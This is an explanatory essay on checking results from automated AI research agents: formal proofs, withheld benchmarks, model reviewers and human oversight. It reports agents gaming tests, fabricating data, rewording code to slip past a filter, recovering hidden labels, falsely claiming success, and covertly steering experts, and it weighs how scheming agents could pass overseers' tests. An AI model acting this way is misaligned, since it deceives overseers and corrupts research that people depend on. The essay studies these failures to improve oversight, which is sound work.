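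Even the easy case needs a careful rule for accepting a change before the agent builds on it. The simplest rule is to train the model with the change, measure its error on text withheld from training, and keep the change if the error is the lowest so far. But two runs of the same program usually give slightly different scores. If an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing at all, the first has a 1/2 chance of beating the original score by luck, the second has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of false improvements is

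1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

The agent would build on all of these false improvements. If adjustments interact, as Karpathy's did, it may also tune later ones to suit a change that had no effect. Repeating a promising run from several random starting points before accepting its result would remove most of the false improvements, but would take several times as much compute.

Most results lack a measure as convenient as a language model's error. Machines can check these results in other ways, but what a pass means depends on the check.

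| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The theorem, as written, follows from its assumptions | Whether the theorem means what people think it means, and whether it is new |
| Held-out measurement | The method scores well on a test that the agent could not see | Whether the score reflects what people care about |
| Review by another model | A second model read the work and found no fault serious enough to reject it | Whether there is a fault that this model can't recognise |

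### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is one of the strictest checkers available. An author, human or machine, writes out the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic, regardless of how persuasive the writing is.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, of which Lean had checked only part. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families, from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that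 about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November. If each family has one main result, no machine has fully checked the main results of about 216 families.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The first manuscript is very unlikely to have had a complete and faithful Lean proof, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar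 tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer statements of dependencies. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

A fully formal collection would have made this hard to do by accident. A Lean proof that uses an earlier theorem must either import the checked version or declare the theorem as an assumption, and Lean can list every assumption behind a result. A gate could reject any result that depends on an unproved assumption. In an ordinary manuscript, the same dependency may be a single phrase referring to a companion paper. According to Infobae, Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised to see an error spread between manuscripts and that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified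 ones first. Announcing those first would have amounted to a machine gate on publication.

A correct proof can still mislead if the theorem is misstated. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "a − b is never negative" therefore has a short, valid proof in Lean for natural numbers, although it is false for ordinary subtraction. Someone who reads only the English summary would think a false claim had been proved. Such errors do occur, and Google DeepMind invites contributors to fix "misformalisations" in its library of conjectures written in Lean, according to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page.

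When an English summary claims more than the Lean theorem it describes, the error spreads mainly through the summary. An agent that imports the theorem gets only what it states, and if the agent's next proof needs the stronger claim, that proof will fail. An agent that plans a month of work around the summary has no such protection. A person can catch the mismatch with reasonable effort by comparing the summary with the definitions and the theorem statement, because Lean's kernel checks the long proof.

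Lean also can't check whether a paper credits the work it draws on. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. The model formalized every argument, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts who read the manuscripts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. An independent advisory group of mathematicians wants laboratories to supply formal proofs wherever possible but still considers human understanding and collective checking necessary, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

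### Tests that the agents never see

Most findings in AI research rest on measurement rather than proof. An agent that claims to have made a model more honest has to measure honesty, and it may find a way to raise the score without making the model much more honest. Researchers guard against this by withholding part of the test from the agent.

The fullest trial of this approach is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Five agents tried to train ten faults out of small language models, one fault at a time. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method got zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. A method was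 also disqualified if it clearly reduced the model's performance on college-level knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
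| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect its answers | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

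These are scores on benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so the withheld tests are more informative. Chen and colleagues withheld one further benchmark for each fault, and the operating system blocked the agents from its data. On all ten withheld benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best withheld score for each fault and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gain persisted. They also ran Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model in conversations of up to five turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation. Chen and colleagues treat Petri as the real test because they had used the withheld benchmarks to choose these methods. When agents tried to improve scores on only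 one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest, because the people submitted an idea once and couldn't refine it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

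The study applies only to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and those measurements are proxies for how a model behaves in use. Nobody checked whether the gains survive long further training, or whether the methods harm abilities outside the three tested areas. The human researchers may not have been the strongest available. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. Most were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and no flagged attempt became a reported method. But Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

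The withheld benchmark also never controlled reuse, since agents could build on any result as soon as it reached the leaderboard. Using the withheld test to decide whether each result could be reused would have weakened the test, since agents learn something about it from every acceptance or rejection. After 150 verdicts they might know a good deal, and agents in Anthropic's April project had already recovered correct labels from a server that returned only scores. A laboratory can reserve a withheld test for a few important decisions, such as which method to use in a large model, or keep paying people to write new tests.

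### A model that reviews code

A second language model can read the work when there is neither a proof nor a good measure. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that does this for data from IXPE, a space telescope that measures the polarization of X-rays. When the agents lack an analysis tool, one writes a brief and another, the coder, writes the tool.

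An automatic gate then applies seven checks. The tool's tests must pass and give the same outcome when run twice. The gate scans the text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, and the code for signs of made-up data. It also checks that the computer can read the code, that the necessary files exist, and that the numbers the tool returns match the recorded output. Next, a model from a different provider than the coder's reads the code and the brief. If the tool passes both reviews, it enters the toolkit, and later analyses can use it without another check. A person decides whether to promote it to a trusted branch, but agents may already be using it by then.

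A separate rule allows a number in a report only if it comes from the recorded output of a toolkit tool or from the original request, or if the report says where it appears in a cited paper. In one run, an agent worked out two missing values outside the toolkit, and the final report still listed them as not measured.

Zhou first had the system repeat a published study of the black-hole system Cygnus X-1. All 14 quantities agreed with the published values to within three standard errors, but all ten figures for the degree of polarization came out low, by between 0.2 and 2.4 standard errors. A check on each number separately would have passed all ten. The system reported the offset but did not find its cause, which a related project traced to how the software weighted the data. In a survey of 29 observations, the system also misinterpreted soundly obtained numbers. It reported a strong correlation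 without recognising that two of the points were misleading because material in front of the source had absorbed part of the X-rays.

To test the gate and the reviewer, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and added 69 control changes with no planted defect. The gate stopped 18 of the defects. Of the 47 that passed it, the reviewer stopped 46 and let one reach a commit, a miss rate of 1/47 ≈ 2.1%. The gate passed all the controls, but the reviewer rejected 40 of them, a false-rejection rate of 40/69 ≈ 58%.

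Missing a defect matters more here than in a pipeline that checks every result, because a tool has to pass only once. Every later number from a defective tool would satisfy the rule about reports, which establishes where a number came from but not whether it is right. Suppose agents submit 100 tools and 20 are defective. At Zhou's rates, the check would accept about 0.3 defective tools (20 × 1/65) and 34 sound ones (80 × 29/69) on the first attempt. About 1% of the accepted tools would be defective, compared with 20% of those submitted.

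That would be an excellent filter, but 2.1% may be too low. With one miss in 47, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. Zhou also took 11 of the planted errors from objections that the reviewer had raised in earlier sessions, so it was already known to catch errors of that kind. Code that the system already treats as correct can also be wrong. A helper function written by a person had been dropping the data from one of the telescope's three detectors, and it was a person who reported the bug.

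The false rejections take time and money, because each uses up one of the coder's five submissions and requires another review. If a sound tool had a 58% chance of rejection every time, it would need 2.4 submissions on average, and about 7% of sound tools would fail all five. The real figures are probably better, since the coder can respond to the objections, most of which pointed to real weaknesses in the controls' tests or code. But in one attempt to repeat the Cygnus X-1 study, the reviewer rejected all five versions of a tool, and the system could recover only eight of the 14 quantities. A case like this leaves later work with fewer results to build on, even though no error has spread.

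Zhou could have chosen a more lenient reviewer. Eight models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls, and the three that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls. A strict reviewer is worth the extra false rejections for a tool that hundreds of analyses will use, but probably not for an exploratory experiment that nobody may ever build on.

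Some checks are easy to pass without fixing the underlying problem. In one case, a lead agent told a coder that tests must never generate data, then supplied a test that generated data. An automated check rejected the file because it contained the word "synthetic". The coder reworded the text, and the reviewer approved the tests with the made-up data still in them.

Reuse spreads good code as well as bad. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation on seven hydrology tasks in which restricting models to validated tools raised the share they solved on the first attempt from about 5% to 82%. The paper also describes an error that such tools can't prevent. One of the team's own pipelines took future values from a climate model, subtracted a baseline from a different kind of dataset, and presented the difference as climate change, although part of it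 was the model's own bias. Both datasets were correct, and only a review of the analysis caught the mistake.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A reviewer trained on much the same text as the coder may share its misconceptions. It would then approve the errors the coder is most likely to make, and a low miss rate on planted defects would not reveal the problem.

The usual reply is to use a reviewer from a different model family. If two reviewers each missed 2.1% of defects independently, only about one defect in 2,200 would get past both. If their blind spots were identical, the second reviewer would catch nothing new. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, and models from different companies still learn from many of the same papers and programs. A second reviewer also adds false rejections. Two independent reviewers as strict as Zhou's would together reject 82% of sound tools.

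Zhou presents shared blind spots as a conjecture, and the evidence so far is limited. In five trials where the coder and the reviewer came from the same provider, the reviewer rejected 2.8 submissions per trial, at least as many as with coders from other providers, so it wasn't visibly more lenient towards its own provider's model. But all five tools eventually passed, and the trials didn't measure how many defects remained in them. To measure blind spots directly, someone would have to collect errors that one family of models makes unprompted and see whether reviewers from that family miss them more often than other reviewers do.

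The same doubt applies to the cheating figure in the Anthropic study. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and the monitor that approved their code, and made the final judgment on suspected cheating. The 2.4% therefore includes only cheating that the model recognised in its own work. The withheld benchmarks are a better safeguard because they test the trained model rather than the agent's account of it. Proof checking is better protected still because Lean's kernel isn't a language model, though a model may well have written the theorem statement.

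### What people would still do

When machines check results, people do much of their work before the agents start. They choose the benchmarks, decide what counts as a pass and read the statements of theorems. They also decide what an agent may do when it can't succeed. Zhou cites an experiment in which models had to analyse missing or insufficient data. The models invented data without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs when they had no way to report failure, and in 3.2% when they could report it.

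Wiener's difficulty applies here too, because people have to write the tests before they know what the agents will do, and Anthropic's April team foresaw none of its agents' tricks. But a faulty test is easier to correct than a tired reviewer's faulty judgment. If someone discovers after ten days that a test is wrong, machines can apply the corrected test to all 540 results the agents have produced. If each check takes half an hour, ten machines would finish in 27 hours. Meanwhile, the agents would have to stop using any result that had passed only the old test.

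People can also inspect a random sample of the results the machines accept, but this is slow if faults are rare. If 1% of accepted results are faulty, a person has to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which takes 37 days at eight a day. If 5% are faulty, the person has to examine only 59, which takes about a week. Planting known defects, as Zhou did, measures the checker's accuracy much sooner, but only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

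The remaining task is to hear appeals. In Zhou's system, the lead agent can dispute a rejection, and the same reviewer model then reconsiders the submission in light of the lead's reply. A laboratory could send these disputes to a person instead. But with a reviewer that rejects 58% of sound work, nine agents would generate about 31 rejections a day, and a person who can handle eight would again face a growing queue. Appeals also correct only one kind of error, because an agent whose faulty result has passed has no reason to appeal. If people spend the whole day on disputes, they will catch none of the faulty results that pass, so the laboratory has to reserve some of their hours for sampling accepted work.

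## The case that people's chance to intervene is mostly nominal

Gates, rollback and machine checking work only if a person who reaches a faulty result in time can tell that it is faulty, or can at least write a test that exposes it. Sceptics doubt that people can do this. Even a reviewer with enough time and the power to intervene has no reason to do so if the result looks right. This objection goes further than the one about volume, because it would still apply if each reviewer had only one result a day to read.

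### An argument from the UK AI Security Institute

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this case about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They examine a plan in which, each round, people and agents together estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, but argue that the estimate could still be disastrously wrong.

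Their first premise is that some of this work is hard to supervise, because there are no clear criteria for success and human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour in use, when nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see what happens. The support for this premise comes from 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without evidence for it. That is fair evidence that experts can be wrong together for decades, but later experiments corrected the physicists, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing usually does this. They doubt that alignment can depend on it, since a laboratory that trusts an overoptimistic estimate may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, and the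 chance to intervene would end at deployment.

The next premise is that agents' errors concentrate where reviewers are weakest. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people, so it removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training removes 70 of those 80, 30 errors remain and reviewers catch 10 of them. Their catch rate falls from 80% to 33%, even though the agent makes fewer errors and the reviewers are as careful as before.

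The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that it escapes notice, because somebody noticed it in these cases. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his team found misleading work that was harder to detect when they tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, both systems fabricated results when experiments went badly, and both ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said it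 took "a lot of sleuthing to track down".

Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. An agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. A reviewer wouldn't think to look for this because a human researcher would hardly do it. The example is hypothetical, but Nesta, a British innovation charity, observed something in the same spirit. It asked an agent to estimate the effects of features of a survey. When the agent worked in the programming language R, it reported effects for individuals on every run, and when it worked in Python, it reported effects for the population. Neither is wrong, but Nesta concluded that the popular software libraries in each language had determined the choice, not the research question. (Human analysts are not immune to this either.)

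A third possibility is that a solution for very advanced systems will rest on concepts that people can't understand at all, in which case more time to review it wouldn't help. This premise rests only on reasoning about the future. Mathematics has a partial answer, since a proof checker can verify steps that no person understands, but nobody has an equivalent for checking the claim that a model will behave well.

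There is more evidence for correlated errors. Agents that share weights and training data may all miss the same thing, as two machine checkers can. Nesta also had agents reanalyse one of its own studies, which compared changes over time between two groups. The agents' modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's human analysts had found that core assumptions of the method didn't hold, but no agent run found this. The estimates varied enough that a reader might have thought the runs were independent, although they all missed the same problem. This is only one reanalysis, but it is a direct observation of what Bowkis and colleagues predict.

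### Ten sound papers and a wrong verdict

Even if every result is sound, people can combine the results into a verdict that is far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that scheming and not scheming seem equally likely at first, that an agent which isn't scheming passes every test, and that a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1% chance of passing all ten, so after ten passes the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case the tests can't detect scheming and every agent passes. A scheming agent then passes all ten with probability

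0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

and the probability of scheming after ten passes is 0.101/1.101 ≈ 9%. That is over 90 times the first answer, although no paper contains an error.

A provenance record would help if it listed the theory as an input to all ten papers. But researchers often don't know which assumptions they share, and Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. A similar danger arises if agents begin to design the metrics that other agents optimize for, because a flaw in a metric would affect every experiment that optimizes for it.

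Bowkis and colleagues conclude that better reviewing won't be enough and that agents have to become reliable at the work that is hard to supervise. Developers could train them on similar but easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgment into parts that people can judge. Both approaches have unsolved problems. Nobody can measure how well the skill carries over without a way to judge the hard task, and the parts of a divided judgment still have to be recombined. A more modest proposal is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did.

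### Fruit flies in a computational biology laboratory

Bowkis and colleagues argue mostly about future systems, but Passi and Singh looked at current ones in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. They did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work.

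One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to compute each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its output file was tidy and the values were within the permitted range, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. When the team read through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With other flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong number.

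Reading the procedure exposed this fault, but such reading is slow. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes, not counting time to consider whether they were right.

Watching an agent while it works has a different weakness, which is that a quick check can miss a serious error. For a task on walking flies, the lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the legs in the plot still alternate.

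The team disagreed about steering, which means setting up the task and its limits before the agent starts. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose its own method and might choose badly. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper code, but the project's supervisor worried that it might "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's competence. A laboratory that only wants the right answer doesn't need to worry about that, but its scientists still have to write the long prompt, and they can only warn the agent about mistakes they expect. In one small experiment, the long prompt led to slightly better results than the short one but made the agent more expensive to run.

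These cases come from one laboratory, so they don't show how common such faults are. They also give the sceptics only limited support, because the team did catch the stand-in fly. Passi and Singh themselves think that people can oversee agents if they have knowledge of the system, a usable view of its actions, control over it and time to intervene. They object to employers and software companies that supply a pause button without the rest and leave the user to take the blame. They also warn that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because users come to expect it to be right.

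### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran an experiment to test whether experts keep their own judgment when they work with an agent. People usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In the full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, worked with Claude Code. Each had to estimate the effect of an advisory programme on a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to continue it.

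Along the way, each analyst had to make four choices between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. The others concerned the method of comparison, which farms to include and how to weight the data. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

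The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had assigned the options, so without any influence agreement would have been about 50%, whatever the analysts preferred. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives rates from 81% for the choice of farms to 92% for the measure of productivity. Analysts who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed it, compared with 6% when the agent agreed.

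The agent also favoured one side on the final recommendation, with less effect. Expansion of the programme was recommended by 54% of analysts when the agent favoured it and 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In the main statistical model the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.069), although TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that a simpler analysis met it (p = 0.037) and that both tests were one-sided. By then the analysts had their own estimate and a threshold to compare it with, but the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This pattern resembles a dependency cascade inside a single analysis, and someone who reviewed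 only the last step would find that the recommendation followed properly from the estimate.

When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. A column in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes the problem that people judge whether AI has influenced them by whether it feels that way, instead of looking for evidence.

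The experiment covered only one task, the researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences strong, and they registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. The most important limitation for reviewers is that both options were defensible, so participants had no fault to miss. TecnoAndroid objects that a person who follows a sound argument hasn't necessarily given up their independence.

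Some evidence even suggests that the agent helped. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes 11 further analysts who worked without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those with one, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who had an agent. The 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average, so the agent may not have caused the difference. Still, a laboratory could reasonably accept some undue influence in exchange for fewer serious errors.

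TecnoAndroid also describes a study in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions and let them answer "I don't know". When people saw deliberately false suggestions from an AI, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants were answering questions rather than reviewing research, so specialists might resist bad advice better.

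### Steering before the work starts

One reply to the sceptics is that people should use their influence earlier, when they choose the question, the data and the method. People still largely make these choices themselves. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents choose experiments, cites a METR assessment of agents inside four leading AI laboratories. METR saw no sign that any of the four let agents set research priorities or allocate money.

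Steering does change what agents do. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial agents financial data and asked whether it contained a signal for timing investments. Each agent analysed the same samples under three sets of instructions. One was neutral, one added that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal, and one added that timing was very unlikely to work. One agent, Opus, reported a signal in 32% of cases after the sceptical sentence, 46% with the neutral instructions and 61% after the optimistic sentence. For another, Terra, the figures were 34%, 68% and 87%. The optimistic sentence also produced more positive findings in data that contained no signal.

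This makes steering a risky safeguard. A researcher who mentions a hunch in the instructions may get it back as a finding and mistake that for confirmation. But the same sensitivity also makes an easy test possible. A laboratory can run an analysis twice, with opposite expectations in the instructions, and send a person only the conclusions that change, so reviewers don't have to spot them by eye. The test won't find a mistake that the agent makes under both instructions, such as the omission in Nesta's reanalysis.

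### Reading the evidence before the explanation

Reviewers usually learn of a result from the agent's account of it. If the agent attributes an odd score to noise, the reviewer looks for noise in the data and will probably find some. The agent's explanation then determines what the reviewer checks, even if every statement in it is true. Passi and Singh add that models' explanations of their own steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

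The remedy is to have the reviewer record a provisional verdict before the software shows the agent's summary. To reach that verdict, the reviewer reads the question and the method, writes down what a sound result should look like, and then examines the data. A reviewer who changes the verdict after seeing the summary has to give a reason. The scientist can judge the plot of the fly's legs this way because they know beforehand that the two lines should alternate.

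The coin-flip experiment only weakly supports this. Analysts who already disagreed with the agent held their position 40% of the time, whereas only 14% of all choices went against the agent. But people who start out opposed are bound to resist more than people with no view, and most of the analysts who disagreed still gave in. A written verdict might be harder to abandon than a remark in a chat. The new order also takes longer, since reviewers can no longer use the summary to decide which parts of a long log to skip.

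### Catching some of the faults

A reviewer can be useful without catching every fault. In the running example, the nine agents finish 41 descendants of a faulty result in 24 hours if nobody stops them. If someone checks the work after each cycle and has a 30% chance of recognising the fault each time, the expected number falls to about 15. After six checks, the chance that the fault is still undetected is 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%.

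That calculation treats each check as an independent chance to catch a fault, which Bowkis and colleagues dispute. Suppose instead that half of all faults each have a 60% chance of being recognised by reviewers at each check, and the other half have no chance. The average chance of catching a fault at the first check is still 30%, but the expected number of descendants is about 23, and half of the faults survive all six checks. Further checks by the same kind of reviewer would hardly change that. A laboratory would do better to add a different kind of check, such as repeating the experiment with separately written code.

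### Which of the four tests people fail

The sceptics' case is about noticing and judging, the first two tests of a real chance to intervene. The 50 analysts had the authority to intervene, since they could overrule the agent whenever they liked, and they had the time, since no other agents were building on their choices while they thought. But most of them lacked a judgment independent of the agent's. There was no fault for them to notice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed one. The fly laboratory did notice a fault, but only because somebody read the procedure behind a result that looked correct.

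How much of a chance people really have to intervene therefore depends on the kind of error. They can settle whether agent A's 71% is right by recounting, however persuasively A explains the figure. But they have to use judgment to decide whether an honesty test measures much about honesty, and after working with an agent for an hour, they may already have adopted its answer. Nobody has measured how common each kind of error is in automated research.

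Authority matters again when ten sound papers lead to an overconfident verdict. A reviewer who can only withdraw individual results has nothing to withdraw, because each paper is correct. Someone has to be able to reject the verdict itself and delay the deployment, even when they can't point to a mistake.

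## Whether early errors spread or are corrected later

Reviewers will miss some faults. Slow review wastes little more than computing time if later experiments expose most early errors, but a whole line of research can be lost if agents keep building on them. Supporters of gates tend to expect errors to spread, while supporters of optimistic reuse tend to expect later experiments to expose them. There is some evidence for each view.

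### Ten stages at 95%

Arguments about this often begin with the calculation for the ten-stage medical pipeline. If each stage is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Lin and Yeh think this is too pessimistic because people correct some errors at the gates, and because the statistical work runs on ordinary R code, which introduces no language-model errors. The R code makes little difference, since leaving one stage out of the calculation raises the figure only to 63%.

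Correction matters much more. Suppose that each later stage has a chance c of catching and repairing an error from an earlier one. An error in the first stage then has nine chances of repair and an error in the last has none, so the final result is free of errors with probability

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.05(1 − c)) × (1 − 0.05(1 − c)²) × ... × (1 − 0.05(1 − c)⁹).

Even modest correction removes much of the problem. The figure is the original 60% with c = 0, and it rises to 72% with c = 10%, 85% with c = 30% and 90% with c = 50%.

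These figures assume that all errors are equally easy to catch. If each later stage instead had a 60% chance of catching any given error in one half and no chance of catching those in the other half, the average chance for a new error would still be 30%, but the final result would be free of errors only 74% of the time instead of 85%. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, explains why later stages might be unable to catch many errors. It argues that science corrects itself because the people who check a result have different equipment, training and incentives from the people who produced it. In a closed AI pipeline, agents that share a model and its training data may propose the hypothesis, run the analysis and validate it, so a replication by another such agent is "not an independent test".

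Jeannot offers no measurements, and people can share blind spots too. The essay mentions psychology and medicine, where researchers relied on common assumptions until independent replications failed. But a shared blind spot could make even the 60% figure too optimistic. If the checker that measured each stage's accuracy missed half of the errors, the true accuracy would be 90% per stage, and the result would fall to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

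### Faults planted in short workflows

To decide where the Sherlock system should place its verifiers, Ro and colleagues planted faults in workflows and measured how much each fault damaged the final answer. The workflows were again graphs of steps that a language model had drawn up. Their tasks came from three benchmarks covering instructions, mathematics and programming.

Ro and colleagues ran each workflow normally and kept its answer. They then planted a fault in one step, reran everything downstream and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer changed. A step's vulnerability was the average change over many faults. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that chance variation wouldn't look like the effect of a fault.

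| Fault | What Ro and colleagues changed | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands its task | The step's instructions | 28.6% |
| The agent loses information | Some or all of the history from earlier steps, which they deleted | 18.7% |
| The agent does the work badly | The step's output, which they replaced with a faulty one | 52.7% |

The shares reflect how often such failures occur in practice, according to an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, reports that the team read records of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure.

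The experiment covered over 100 graphs and 15,000 recorded runs. Faults in the final step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first step. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps could often correct them. The result for the final step is almost inevitable, since no later step can correct a fault there. The result for the first step is more informative. If an agent misreads the task at the start, the later steps may correctly carry out the wrong task.

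Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable, but fan-out made little or no difference. Fan-out matters a great deal in the formula for cascades because the formula counts affected results, whereas Ro and colleagues measured damage to one final answer. An error that reaches five steps of such a workflow can spoil only that answer, but in a research pipeline the five steps would be separate findings, and all five could be wrong.

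The result for middle steps is good evidence that errors can fade, but correction is probably easier in these tasks than in research. The tasks are short and have known answers, so a later step may be able to work out the answer from the original question. Some of the planted outputs were also inconsistent with the rest of the work, which makes them easier to notice than a reported 71% that should have been 74%. Ro and colleagues left out failures of verification because Sherlock was meant to deal with those separately, but in research, an agent wrongly accepting bad work is one of the main ways an error survives. A correct final answer also doesn't mean that any agent repaired the faulty step. If that step's output were in a shared forum, another agent could still use it.

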